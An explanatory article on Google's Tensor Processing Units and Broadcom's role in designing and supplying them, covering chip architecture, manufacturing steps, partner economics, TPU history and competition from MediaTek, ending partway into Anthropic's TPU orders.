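# Broadcom's agreement to develop and supply Google's TPUs through 2031

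## What a TPU is and who does what in making one

The Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designed for training and running neural networks. Broadcom, a semiconductor and software company, helps Google make it. Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google in a filing of 6 April 2026. Under the Long Term Agreement, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of TPUs. Under the Supply Assurance Agreement, it will supply networking and other components for Google's next-generation AI racks until as late as 2031. Broadcom gave no prices or volumes.

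Developing and supplying TPUs involves a long series of jobs. Google does some of them, Broadcom does others, and Broadcom outsources many to factories in Asia. How much the agreements are worth to each company depends on how the work is divided.

### A chip for multiplying matrices

A neural network is a series of layers. Most layers take in a list of numbers, multiply them by a table, or matrix, of stored numbers (the parameters, or weights) and add up the products. In symbols, output number i is the sum over j of W_ij × x_j, where x is the incoming list and W is the table. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs needs 65,536 multiplications for each list, and the layers of a large language model are far bigger. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network and adjusting the tables. Inference runs the finished network for users. Both consist mostly of multiplying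 matrices.

An ordinary processor (a CPU) is bad at this because it fetches numbers from memory, multiplies them, writes the result back and starts again, and the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. A GPU, the general-purpose parallel processor that Nvidia sells and that most AI outside Google runs on, has thousands of arithmetic units working at once. But it has to support many kinds of software, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, so each unit still reads its inputs from registers or shared memory and stores its results there.

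Google gave up that flexibility in the TPU, whose core is a grid of multiply-and-add circuits, 256 rows by 256 columns in recent generations, each wired directly to its neighbors. The chip first loads a block of weights into the grid, one per cell, then streams in the input numbers. Each cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds the product to a running total from the previous cell, and passes the total on. The finished sums come out at the far side without the grid accessing memory in between. This design is called a systolic array and dates back to the 1970s. Norman Jouppi, Google's lead TPU architect, credits it in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025) with reusing each fetched number more than a hundred times and cutting the energy overhead of each operation by more than a factor of ten.

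Google's explanation compares the TPU with a CPU, which, unlike a TPU, can run a word processor. A TPU differs less from a GPU, because Nvidia has built matrix units into its data-center GPUs since 2017, which Google's explanation leaves out. The remaining difference is mainly in purpose. A GPU also runs physics simulations and other customer workloads, and Nvidia sells the same part to everybody.

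Jouppi ranks the links between chips as the TPU's second key feature, after the systolic array. A large model does not fit on one chip, so TPUs constantly pass numbers to each other over a dedicated network that Google calls the inter-chip interconnect. When planning the second TPU, Jouppi's team estimated that this network would be 50 times faster and 10 times cheaper than Ethernet, the standard way of wiring computers together, because it skips Ethernet's layers of protocol and runs largely over short copper connections. Broadcom specialises in the circuits that drive such links.

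### From an idea to a data center

Google first decides the architecture: how many grids and how much memory the chip has, which number formats it uses, and how the chips connect. Its engineers then write the logic, which is code that describes what every circuit does at each tick of the clock. *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*, published in 2023 by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, credits Google with most of the design of every TPU up to the fifth generation, and Broadcom with "varying amounts" of help in the middle and later stages.

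The next step is physical design, which turns the logic into a layout. The layout sets where billions of transistors sit and how the wires run between them, so that signals arrive on time and no part of the chip overheats. Broadcom enters at this stage. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the graphics-chip market, describes Broadcom as translating Google's specifications into silicon that a factory can make. Google's engineers were evidently close to this work too, at least for the second and third TPUs. Jouppi describes the second as a single joint design running from the compiler down to the physical layout, and recalls that a tighter layout made room for a second matrix unit in each core of the third. Public sources don't establish how much of the layout Google does itself, and the split may well have changed from one generation to the next.

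Broadcom also supplies ready-made circuits. The best known is SerDes, short for serializer/deserializer, which combines many slow parallel signals from inside the chip into a few very fast ones that can travel down a cable. A matching circuit at the other end separates them again. The second TPU had 64 of these fast lanes, each running at 40 gigabits per second. Broadcom's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the American securities regulator, describes the company's custom-chip business as a platform for combining logic with SerDes, processor cores and memory. Broadcom calls the AI chips it makes this way custom accelerators, or XPUs.

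When the layout is finished and checked, the design team "tapes out" by sending a file with the shapes of every layer to the foundry, the company that manufactures the chip. The usual file format dates from 1978, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*. That file is used to make the masks, the stencils through which light prints the pattern onto silicon. Correcting a mistake after this point usually means making new masks and waiting for new wafers.

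The foundry is TSMC, of Taiwan, which made every TPU through the fifth generation. For later generations, Jon Peddie Research says Broadcom coordinates fabrication with TSMC. Broadcom has no leading-edge factory of its own, and TSMC produced about 95% of the wafers it got from contract manufacturers in fiscal 2025. Broadcom generally has no long-term capacity commitments from these manufacturers, and it warns investors that TSMC could favor other customers at short notice. Broadcom's ability to supply Google therefore depends on TSMC allocating it enough capacity.

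High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of chips placed close enough to the processor to feed it data quickly. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that Samsung and SK Hynix had supplied HBM for TPUs since the second generation. It is less clear who orders it. According to VectorShift's (2025) summary of Broadcom's earnings call for the last quarter of fiscal 2025, an analyst asked whether Broadcom had enough HBM to meet its backlog. The question suggests that Broadcom buys at least some of the HBM for TPUs, though it concerned all of Broadcom's customers, not just Google.

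Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one working part. Broadcom oversees this with TSMC, and its executives said on the same call that it was building a plant in Singapore to bring some packaging in-house. Testing comes next. Broadcom names TSMC, Foxconn and three specialist contractors for assembly and testing across its whole business, but doesn't say which of them handles TPUs.

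Testing also reveals the yield, the share of chips that work. CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* (2026) reported Broadcom chief executive Hock Tan's argument that the hard part is making chips in volume at an acceptable yield, and that making a working chip in the laboratory is easier. In a transcript from VectorShift (2026), Tan says Broadcom brings its AI customers silicon design, process technology, advanced packaging and networking. Tan has an interest in promoting Broadcom, but the list fits outsiders' descriptions fairly well.

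Finished chips go onto boards, four to a board, and 16 boards go into a rack with host computers, a switch and power supplies. *TPUv7*, from SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), describes this layout for the seventh generation. Contract manufacturers usually do this kind of assembly, but less is documented about this step than about the chip itself, and Broadcom does not tie any of its named contractors to Google's racks. Broadcom does say that it sometimes sells whole racks built around its XPUs, so the boundary between chip supplier and system supplier is not fixed.

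TPUs within a rack are connected by copper. Racks are connected by optical fiber, through switches that Google can reconfigure to join racks into larger groups or route around a broken rack. Such a group, which Google calls a pod, can contain thousands of chips. A separate data-center network links the pods. Broadcom sells switch chips, network cards and optical components for AI data centers. The Supply Assurance Agreement presumably covers such parts, though the filing mentions only "networking and other components".

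### How a design partner earns its money

Broadcom can earn money from a custom chip during both development and production. During development, the customer pays non-recurring engineering fees for the engineering work, and Broadcom books most of this revenue gradually, as it incurs the costs. Once production starts, the customer pays for each chip delivered, and Broadcom earns its margin after covering wafers, packaging and testing. Some customers pay a further fee to have their orders filled first. These are Broadcom's practices across its business, and which of them apply to Google, and at what rates, is not public.

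For a chip that sells in large numbers, the second stream matters more, but it is also less certain. Broadcom tells its investors that winning a design does not guarantee sales, because a customer can delay, cancel, buy from a competitor or use a chip of its own. Broadcom may also be unable to sell leftover custom chips to anybody else.

Nvidia, by contrast, pays for the design of its GPUs itself, sells them to many customers and recovers the cost in the price. Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia charges about four times its cost, a gross margin of roughly 75%, and note that it also earns a margin on the processors, switches and cables around the GPU. Google pays Broadcom a margin too, which they call "hefty", but it falls mainly on the chip. They estimated in November 2025 that owning and running a seventh-generation TPU cost Google about 44% less than the equivalent share of an Nvidia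 GB200 server. That estimate comes from an outside model with assumed prices, and it applies to a buyer of enormous volume. A company that needed a few thousand chips would never earn back the engineering fees.

Google could also do all the work before manufacturing itself, by hiring the physical designers, licensing or developing its own SerDes, and contracting directly with TSMC and the packaging firms. The industry calls this customer-owned tooling. The buyer avoids paying the partner's margin but has to pay for every mistake. In practice the large cloud companies mix the approaches. Creative Strategies' *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market* describes them as outsourcing whatever is scarce, risky or urgent, while trying to take back the layers where doing the work themselves lowers cost or improves control. Tan has called fears about customer-owned tooling overblown, though as Broadcom's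 chief executive he has an interest in saying so. It is probably more useful to ask which layers a customer takes back, and when, since it can take back many of them without announcing a break with its partner.

### What a failed design costs

In September 2026 Tan estimated that redesigning a chip takes about $30 million and six months. The money pays for engineering, new masks and another run through the foundry, while the time is spent waiting for wafers, packaging them and testing again.

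The $30 million for a redesign is small compared with the cost of a six-month delay. SiliconANGLE reported that same month that Tan also expected Broadcom to ship "tens of billions of dollars worth of processors" to Google each year, so a six-month delay would make at least $10 billion of chips late. Google announced its seventh TPU generation in April 2025 and its eighth in April 2026, and at that pace the delay would use up half the time before the next chip is due. The buildings and power contracts also cost money whether or not the chips have arrived. Tan has an obvious interest in stressing the danger, since avoiding it is a large part of what Broadcom sells, but the delay would cost more than the redesign even if the redesign cost three times as much.

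If Google moved a chip from Broadcom to another firm halfway through a generation, it could presumably take the architecture and logic, which are largely its own work, but much of the rest would have to be redone. The layout contains Broadcom's SerDes, and the new partner would have to replace it with circuits of a different size and shape, which would shift everything near them. The new layout would need its own checks, masks and first run at the foundry, and the package would need testing again. This would be at least a redesign, by a team new to the chip, so six months looks like a minimum. Changing the foundry too would be harder still. Broadcom designs most of its products for one particular process, typically at one factory, and describes qualifying a new manufacturer as lengthy and often expensive.

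This is why buyers seldom change partners in the middle of a generation. They wait for the next one, or they give the newcomer a separate chip and leave the existing design with the current partner. A partner with a chip in production is therefore fairly safe until the buyer chooses a partner for the next generation, but much less safe after that. Broadcom warns that failing to win one generation may keep it from winning later ones.

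### Counting orders in gigawatts

AI companies now often state their chip orders in gigawatts. A gigawatt of compute is the AI hardware that one gigawatt of electric power can run. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to about one million seventh-generation TPUs, and they describe the build-out as more than one gigawatt. That is roughly a kilowatt or somewhat more per chip, including its share of the host computers, network and cooling. The number of chips per gigawatt changes with every generation, falling when each chip draws more power. Companies also do not always say whether they mean the power that reaches the hardware or the power of the whole site.

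The unit became common because power and buildings can run short before chips do. In September 2026, Tan told analysts, "We can ship significantly more" (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*), but wondered whether customers could deploy the chips on time. Patel and colleagues had named power as Google's main bottleneck in November 2025.

Converting gigawatts into sales in dollars requires a number of chips per gigawatt, a price per chip, and an assumption about how much of the rack Broadcom supplies. Broadcom's gigawatt figures also vary. Its April filing put Anthropic's additional TPU capacity from 2027 at approximately 3.5 gigawatts. On its June earnings call, Broadcom described the April agreement as being for "another five gigawatts", according to a transcript from VectorShift (2026). Either the order had grown in two months or the two statements counted different things, and Broadcom's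 wording does not make clear which.

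## 2013 to 2022: why Google built its own chip and how Broadcom came in

### The 2013 forecast

Google's engineers began discussing special hardware for their data centers in 2006 but for seven years decided against it. Few programs could use such chips, and those few could run for free on spare capacity that Google already had, according to Jouppi, Young and colleagues in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017).

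In 2013 Google was considering neural networks for speech recognition on a global scale. Its engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centers. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described the estimate in *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), Google's own history of the chip, as "back-of-the-napkin math" for hundreds of millions of users. The factor of two can't be checked without the calculation, and the demand did not exist yet. But the estimate didn't have to be accurate to justify designing a chip, because even a 30% expansion of Google's data centers would presumably have cost far more.

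Google set out to build a chip for inference that would deliver ten times as much computing per dollar as a GPU, and it bought GPUs for training. The team first tried FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can rewire after manufacture, but dropped them because the GPUs of the time were faster. It then designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months. To save time, the team put the TPU on a card that fitted a disk slot in existing servers and included few energy-saving features, so the chip still drew 88% of its full power at a tenth of its full load. Andy Swing, one of the engineers, told Gartenberg that Google had expected to build fewer than 10,000 TPUs but built more than 100,000.

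### The first TPU

The first TPU, which Google began using in 2015, had a single 256-by-256 grid of units that multiplied and added 8-bit integers. Training needs more precise numbers, but a trained network usually still works well after its weights are rounded to 8 bits. Multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers.

The chip's peak speed follows from the size of the grid and the clock rate, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations:

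- 256 × 256 = 65,536 multiply-add units
- 65,536 × 2 = 131,072 operations per clock tick
- 131,072 × 700 million ticks per second ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

The TPU rarely got near that peak, because its memory could deliver only 34 billion bytes of weights per second. To keep the grid busy at 46 trillion multiply-adds per second, the chip had to use each byte about 1,350 times. One of Google's networks handled 200 requests at a time, so it used each weight 200 times. That limited it to about 15% of the peak, or 14 trillion operations per second, and Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion. Another network, which reused its weights far more, reached 86 trillion.

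They tested six neural networks of the kinds that made up 95% of the inference in Google's data centers. Two were plain stacks of layers (61% of TPU use), two were recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text (29%), and two were convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition (5%). One helped rank search results, and another came from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. They compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google had in its data centers at the time.

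On average, with each kind of network weighted by how much Google used it, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Intel chip and 15 times as fast as the K80. These figures are per chip, and a K80 card holds two. The TPU ranged from 60 times as fast as the K80 on one network to no faster on another. Performance per watt for the whole TPU server was 17 to 34 times the Intel server's and 14 to 16 times the K80 server's.

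This comparison was a fair test of the choice Google faced in 2015, but it overstated the advantage of custom chips over GPUs in general. The K80 used 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, while the TPU used 8-bit arithmetic. Google also ran the K80 with its Boost mode off, because the faster clock would have required more power and cooling and therefore fewer cards per server. On the one network where the team tried Boost, it raised speed by a factor of 1.4 and power by a factor of 1.3. If every network had gained as much, the TPU's lead would have fallen from 15 times to about 11.

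The time limit mattered more. The developers of one network required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds, which forced the K80 to work in small batches at 37% of its best throughput, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. The TPU was 17 times as fast as the K80 under that limit, but the same measurements make it just under 8 times as fast without the limit. Google needed fast answers because people use slow services less, but a company processing a backlog of photos overnight would have had no such limit.

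The Intel chip had a similar handicap. It ran the networks in floating point, and the one network the team rewrote for 8-bit arithmetic ran about 3.5 times as fast. If all six networks had sped up that much, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt, excluding the host server's power, would have dropped from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

By the time the paper appeared, Nvidia also had a newer GPU, the P40, which could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues left it out because Google couldn't have bought it in early 2015. They added that the TPU would have been about three times as fast with the K80's type of memory. Both points are reasonable, but the P40 still cut the TPU's lead in peak speed from 33 times to 2, since the K80 as Google ran it peaked at 2.8 trillion operations per second per chip. The TPU kept a larger advantage in power, as it was rated at 75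 watts and the P40 at 250.

### Training, liquid cooling and larger pods

In late 2014, while the factory was still making the first TPU, Google's engineers realized that a shortage of training capacity was holding back new models. Norman Jouppi told Gartenberg that many people considered a training chip too complex to attempt, and the team responded by building a supercomputer for training.

Training is much harder than inference. In a talk recorded in *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (Cutress, 2020), Google's engineers put inference at about a billion operations and training at 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup>. Inference is also easy to spread over many machines because each can answer its own users, but in training, slow links between chips can delay the whole computation.

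The second TPU, from 2017, therefore added support for training and links between chips. It also introduced SparseCores, small processors for the huge lookup tables in advertising and recommendation models. Google connected 256 of these TPUs to form its first pod. The third TPU, in 2018, added liquid cooling, and its pods had 1,024 chips. The fourth, in 2020, had a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second, compared with 123 trillion for the third, and its pods had 4,096 chips.

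Jouppi also said that the team chose to give up the last 10–20% of possible optimization because nobody knew what models would look like in two to eight years. That looks like a good decision, since a chip built around recurrent networks would have been poorly suited to later work. Recurrent networks fell from 29% of TPU work in 2016 to 2% in October 2022, while transformers, the type of network behind large language models, rose from zero to 57%. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures are for inference and the later ones are for training.

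### The optical switches of TPU v4

Quadrupling the pod again created a wiring problem. In the third generation, each chip was linked to four neighbors in a flat grid, and extra links connected opposite edges of the grid, forming a shape called a torus. Some of these edge-to-edge links were too long for copper and had to be optical, which cost more than ten times as much. The wiring was also fixed, which was a problem because a training job needs all of its chips working at once, and in a machine with about a thousand host servers, some servers are nearly always down.

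Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, describe how Google solved both problems with optical circuit switches. The construction goes like this:

1. The basic unit is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 chips, which fits in one rack with 16 host servers. Copper cables connect the chips inside it.
2. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 chips on it, and each of those has one link pointing outward. That makes 6 × 16 = 96 optical links per rack.
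3. Links in matching positions on opposite faces go to the same switch. The 96 links form 48 such pairs, so every rack connects to 48 switches, with two fibers to each.
4. Each switch has 128 working ports, plus 8 spares for testing and repairs. At two ports per rack, it has room for 64 racks, and 64 racks of 64 chips make 4,096.

The switch contains tiny mirrors. Light comes in from one fiber, bounces off the mirrors and leaves through another, and tilting the mirrors changes which fibers are joined. When a rack is used by itself, the switches join its right face to its own left face, and do the same for the other two directions. To put racks A and B in a row, the switches join A's right face to B's left and B's right face to A's left. The change takes milliseconds and doesn't require moving any cables.

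The switch never converts the light into electrical signals or reads the data, so it needs very little power and can carry faster signals later on. However, each input can go to only one output at a time. In TPU v4, these connections stay fixed throughout a training job.

A rough calculation shows how much the switches help when servers break. Suppose each host server works 99.5% of the time and failures are independent. A job on 1,024 chips needs 256 hosts. With fixed wiring, the chance that every host in a particular group of 256 is working is 0.995<sup>256</sup>, or about 28%. With the switches, the job can use any 16 complete racks. All 16 hosts in a rack are working about 92% of the time, so around 59 of the 64 racks are usually available, enough for three such jobs, which need 48. Jouppi and colleagues also get three jobs, or 75% of the machine, and find that this holds even if hosts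 work only 99% of the time. They say that without the switches, hosts would have to work 99.9% of the time for reasonable results.

The switches also made installation faster. Google could not use a third-generation pod until all 1,024 chips and every cable were installed and tested, so one late component delayed the whole pod. With the fourth generation, it could use each rack as soon as that rack was ready. This is a considerable advantage for a company that buys its chips through an outside supplier, because it can use a partial delivery.

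Google could also change the shape of a job's network to suit the model. Changing the shape and how the model was divided among 512 chips made one language model train 2.3 times as fast as it had with a novice's settings. Similar changes made GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, train 1.2 times as fast as it had with an expert's settings.

This optical equipment accounted for less than 5% of the machine's cost and less than 3% of its power. Google's engineers estimated that replacing the 48 optical switches with InfiniBand, a network standard common in GPU clusters, would have required 568 switches. In their simulations, InfiniBand made exchanges between chips 1.2 to 2.4 times slower, but training might have slowed by as little as 10% because chips spend only part of their time communicating. Reliability and flexibility are therefore stronger arguments for the optical switches than speed.

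Google developed the switch itself. *TPU v4* calls it the Google Palomar, and *Mission Apollo* (2022) covers its use in Google's general data-center networks. *Mission Apollo* thanks unnamed "industry/vendor partners" in its acknowledgements, so Broadcom may have supplied parts, but there is no sign that it designed the system.

The fourth TPU was about twice as fast as the third on Google's workloads. In systems of about 4,000 chips, it was 1.15 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 on a standard language benchmark and 1.67 times as fast on an image benchmark. In smaller systems, it drew roughly half to three quarters of the A100's power on the same two tests. The comparison was fairer than the one in 2015 because both chips dated from 2020 and used a 7-nanometer process. Nvidia had announced the A100's successor, the H100, by the time the paper came out, but Jouppi and colleagues excluded it because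 the big cloud services did not offer it yet. The fourth TPU's lead over Nvidia was much smaller than the first's had been, but Google was doing more than 90% of its training on TPUs.

### How Broadcom came in

Hock Tan says Broadcom has worked on every TPU generation, starting with the first. The evidence is good for the later generations but thin for the first, and whichever company worked on that one was not Broadcom in its current form.

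In 2013 Tan was running the chip company Avago. Avago bought LSI, which designed custom chips for other firms, in 2014. It completed its purchase of the original Broadcom in early 2016 and took that company's name. Broadcom's *Success in Custom Silicon Accelerators* (2022), a slide deck for investors, describes its custom-chip division as combining groups from Avago, LSI and Agere, which LSI had bought earlier. The first TPU was already at the factory in late 2014. If Google had an outside design partner for that chip, it could have been LSI or Avago, in which case today's Broadcom would have inherited the relationship.

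A reader of *The Chip Letter*, a newsletter by the pseudonymous Babbage, argued in a comment that LSI was the "logical original partner". Babbage agreed and promised a correction. The reader's guess is plausible, but the comment cited no document or first-hand knowledge.

Google's accounts don't establish whether Broadcom worked on the first TPU. The acknowledgements in the 2017 paper thank Google's leadership and two colleagues, and mention no design partner. Feldman (2016), reporting on the chip's unveiling, credited Google's engineers, and Gartenberg's history does not mention Broadcom even for the later chips. These omissions are weak evidence that Broadcom wasn't involved, since Google left Broadcom out of its history even after publicly calling it a partner. The first TPU also had less need of Broadcom's specialities, because it used ordinary memory and had no links to other TPUs. The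 second needed both high-bandwidth memory and fast links between chips, so the partnership probably became much more important to Google then.

The earliest detailed evidence comes from August 2020, when Cherney (2020), in *How Broadcom May Have Helped Make Google’s Latest AI Chip*, reported on a note by J.P. Morgan analyst Harlan Sur. Sur wrote that Broadcom had co-designed all four TPU generations, had begun producing the fourth as its first 7-nanometer processor, and was already designing the fifth. He also said that Broadcom was fabricating, packaging and testing the chips, though TSMC fabricated them. Neither company responded to Cherney's questions.

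Sur did not say how J.P. Morgan knew this, and was recommending Broadcom's shares at the time, but later evidence supports parts of the note. Google's engineers confirmed in 2023 that the fourth TPU was a 7-nanometer chip in use from 2020. Sur put Broadcom's revenue from custom chips at $750 million for 2020, up from $50 million in 2016. This presumably means chips for computing, since Broadcom also had an older business in custom chips for network equipment. In slides for a March 2024 investor meeting, Broadcom (2024) put AI at less than 5% of its $17 billion in semiconductor revenue for 2020, or under $850 million. Sur's figure is consistent with that, although Broadcom's AI revenue also includes network chips.

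Another clue is in one of the 2022 slides, which compares the fourth TPU's speed with that of Nvidia's A100 and counts Broadcom's AI chips in production: three in 2018, five in 2020 and nine in 2022. Google had three TPUs in use by 2018 and five by 2020, including an inference-only version of the fourth generation. If those are the same chips, Broadcom was counting the first TPU as its own. The match could easily be a coincidence, because Broadcom had other customers for custom chips, and the nine in 2022 can't all have been TPUs. Broadcom did not say on the slide that Google was a customer.

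In June 2024, *Broadcom has recently won Google's next-gen AI ASIC chip design* (2024) quoted a J.P. Morgan note that repeated the bank's claim, counting seven generations of AI chips that Broadcom had helped Google bring to market. The note comes from the same bank, so it adds little independent support for Broadcom's role in the first generation. SemiAnalysis does not break down Broadcom's "varying amounts" of help by generation.

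Google confirmed the partnership in September 2023, when it told Reuters that Broadcom had been "an excellent partner". SiliconANGLE's *Google reaffirms Broadcom chip partnership* (2023), which carried the statement, said that Google had developed four later versions of the TPU with Broadcom after unveiling the first. Google did not say in the statement when the partnership began. At the March 2024 meeting, Broadcom identified the buyers of its custom AI chips only as Customer #1, #2 and #3. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst who attended, said in Futurum Group's *Broadcom “Enabling AI Infrastructure” Investor Meeting 2024* that "rumor has it" the first two were Google and Meta.

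## 2023 to March 2026: doubts about Broadcom's place and a surge in demand

In September 2023, Google called Broadcom "an excellent partner" in response to a news report that it might drop the company. Reports in 2025 named MediaTek of Taiwan as a likely rival for the TPU work. By then the work was worth far more, because Google needed many more chips and an outside customer had ordered TPUs by the rack.

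### The dispute over price

On 21 September 2023, Wayne Ma, Anissa Gardizy and Jon Victor of the technology news site The Information reported in *To Reduce AI Costs, Google Wants to Ditch Broadcom* that Google executives had "extensively discussed" dropping Broadcom as early as 2027, in which case Google would design its TPUs entirely in-house. The executives had set this goal earlier that year, after a months-long standoff over Broadcom's prices.

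The account relied on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the effort. That person could have known what the executives had discussed, but perhaps not what they would decide. The executives set the goal during a dispute over price, so it may also have been a negotiating tactic.

The Information added that leaving could save Google billions of dollars a year. That seems too high given Google's purchases at the time. J.P. Morgan analysts had estimated in May that Broadcom would earn $3 billion from Google in 2023, according to Reuters' *Google expects no change in its relationship with AI chip supplier Broadcom* (2023). Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs, but its chip division had a gross margin of about 68% in late 2025. At that margin, Broadcom's gross profit on $3 billion would be about $2 billion, and Google would have had to spend some of that on its own engineers and circuits.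 The savings estimate was presumably based on Google buying far more TPUs by 2027.

Growth in volume is the main reason to doubt that a design partner will keep its place. An in-house team costs roughly the same whether Google orders 100,000 chips or a million, but Broadcom earns a margin on every chip. Suppose, for illustration, that Broadcom keeps half of what Google pays and that doing the same work in-house would cost $1 billion a year. By replacing Broadcom, Google would break even at $2 billion of purchases a year and save $9 billion at $20 billion. But a failed design would also cost more at the higher volume.

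In Google's fullest reply, a spokesperson wrote to Bloomberg that the company was working productively with Broadcom "and multiple other suppliers for the long term" and saw "no change in our engagement" (Bloomberg, *Broadcom Falls on Report of Google Weighing AI Chip Replacement*, 2023). Broadcom did not comment. Its shares fell by as much as 4.3% that day, then recovered about half of the loss after Google's statement.

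Investors were right to be only partly reassured. Google didn't deny that its executives had discussed leaving Broadcom, and a plan to leave in 2027 would not have required any change in 2023. J.P. Morgan's analysts believed Google had already chosen Broadcom for the sixth TPU, so the earliest chip at risk was probably the seventh. The phrase "multiple other suppliers" was also awkward for Broadcom, because The Information had reported that Google had been working since 2022 to replace Broadcom with Marvell, another American chip designer, as the supplier of the chips that connect servers to Ethernet switches.

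Broadcom kept the seventh-generation TPU, which Google calls Ironwood. This doesn't disprove the 2023 report, which gave 2027 as the date.

### MediaTek

On 17 March 2025 The Information reported that Google was preparing to work with MediaTek, which is best known for smartphone chips, on the next version of the TPU, due for production in 2026. Reuters' *Google preparing to partner with Taiwan's MediaTek on next AI chip* (2025) repeated the main points. The Information cited people involved in the project, which is better sourcing than one person's account of executives' discussions. It also cited a Broadcom employee who said Google had not cut ties with Broadcom. Google, MediaTek and Broadcom did not respond to Reuters.

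Google reportedly chose MediaTek because it charged less per chip than Broadcom and had a strong relationship with TSMC. The price motive fits the 2023 dispute. The TSMC relationship mattered because TSMC's capacity was scarce, and a second partner with its own allocation might get Google more wafers.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly partnering with MediaTek for next-generation TPU production* (2025), MediaTek would handle the input/output modules, which manage communication between the main processors and the components around them. Google would presumably keep more of the central design. If so, it was looking for competition in the part of the chip where Broadcom was hardest to replace, because the input/output modules contain the fast SerDes circuits. MediaTek would only need to supply working SerDes and get the chip manufactured, without matching everything else Broadcom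 did.

In December 2025, the Taiwanese newspaper *Economic Daily News* reported that MediaTek had won orders for the v8e, a successor to its first TPU, which the paper called the v7e. It expected the v7e to enter risk production, an early factory run before a chip is fully proven, by the end of March 2026. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed the report that MediaTek had originally secured about 10,000 wafers a year of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, for its Google work in 2026, and had since doubled that to 20,000. TSMC was reportedly planning a more than sevenfold increase by 2027.

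These numbers came from unnamed people in the supply chain. TechNode's *MediaTek reportedly secures major orders for two generations of Google TPUs* (2025) gives nearly the same details, so it is probably another account of the same story rather than independent confirmation. MediaTek declined to comment.

MediaTek's own statements are better evidence, though the company never named the customer. On its 4 February 2026 earnings call, MediaTek (2026) forecast more than $1 billion of revenue from custom data-center chips in 2026 and "multiple billion" in 2027. Chief executive Rick Tsai said the company was committed to a follow-on project with revenue starting in 2028. A J.P. Morgan analyst described the current project as "largely the domain of one vendor until very recently", which fits Broadcom and the TPU. Tsai replied that MediaTek did not comment on competitors. A Citi analyst described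 MediaTek's role as mainly SerDes and "turnkey service", meaning that it also manages production. Tsai did not dispute this and said the next chip would involve more work for MediaTek and its customer.

By February 2026 MediaTek almost certainly had a small part of the TPU work. Tsai thought custom data-center chips had a reasonable chance of reaching 20% of MediaTek's revenue in 2027. MediaTek's total revenue in 2025 was $19.1 billion. If its other businesses stayed at that size, custom chips would have to bring in about $4.8 billion to reach 20%. Broadcom's AI business brought in considerably more than that in a single quarter. MediaTek mattered to Google because it could become a much larger supplier later, and Google's decisions from June 2026 onward would test whether it would.

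Both companies' chief executives also had to address whether Google, or a customer like it, might eventually do without either company. In December 2025 Hock Tan argued that a company developing language models has to decide where to put its engineers, and that chip technology moves too fast for most of them to develop chips alone while Nvidia keeps improving its GPUs. Two months later Tsai made a similar case, saying that companies take partners while a market is growing quickly and tend to work alone only once it matures. This is a reasonable argument for having a partner, but not for choosing any particular one. Tan also said two of Broadcom's other customers wanted to "control their own destiny" by making their own accelerators, and a customer that wants independence from Nvidia may well want it from Broadcom too.

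### More tokens than chips

Google measures its AI use in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. In May 2025 it announced that it was processing 480 trillion a month. In remarks that Google (2025) published that July, chief executive Sundar Pichai put the number at more than 980 trillion. By October it was over 1.3 quadrillion, more than 20 times as many as a year before, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). (Alphabet is Google's parent company.)

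Tokens are only a rough guide to how many chips Google needs, because a small model uses much less computing per token than a large one, and Google did not break down the total. Growth had also slowed. The count doubled between the May and July announcements, then rose by about a third by October, a rate that would still triple it in a year.

Google's spending on TPUs was already rising. The research firm Omdia estimated that Google spent $6 billion to $9 billion on them in 2024, two to three times J.P. Morgan's estimate for 2023. But Omdia based its range on Broadcom's target for AI chip revenue, so the range is partly a guess about how much of that revenue came from Google.

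Alphabet's total capital spending, which also covers buildings, power equipment and other hardware, was $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025. In February 2026, Pichai forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026 (*Q4 earnings call*). Even at that level, he expected Google to remain short of capacity all year, Fortune (2026) reported. "We've been supply constrained even as we've been ramping up our capacity," he said, according to CRN's *Google CEO On Being ‘Supply Constrained,’ Gemini 3 Wins, AI Sales*. Google's cloud business had a $240 billion order backlog.

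An analyst asked Pichai on that call what worried Google's leaders most. He named computing capacity and listed power, land and the supply chain as limits, according to *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai Says AI Capacity Is What 'Keeps Us Up'* (Gairola, 2026). A better contract with Broadcom would help only with the supply chain.

### Anthropic's orders

Until 2025 almost all of Broadcom's TPU business depended on how many chips Google wanted for its own data centers. Anthropic changed that.

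On 23 October 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs. The expansion was "worth tens of billions of dollars" and would bring "well over a gigawatt" of capacity online in 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* gives the same figures. Anthropic had used Google's cloud since 2023, and both companies said it chose TPUs for their performance for the price, their efficiency and its experience with them.

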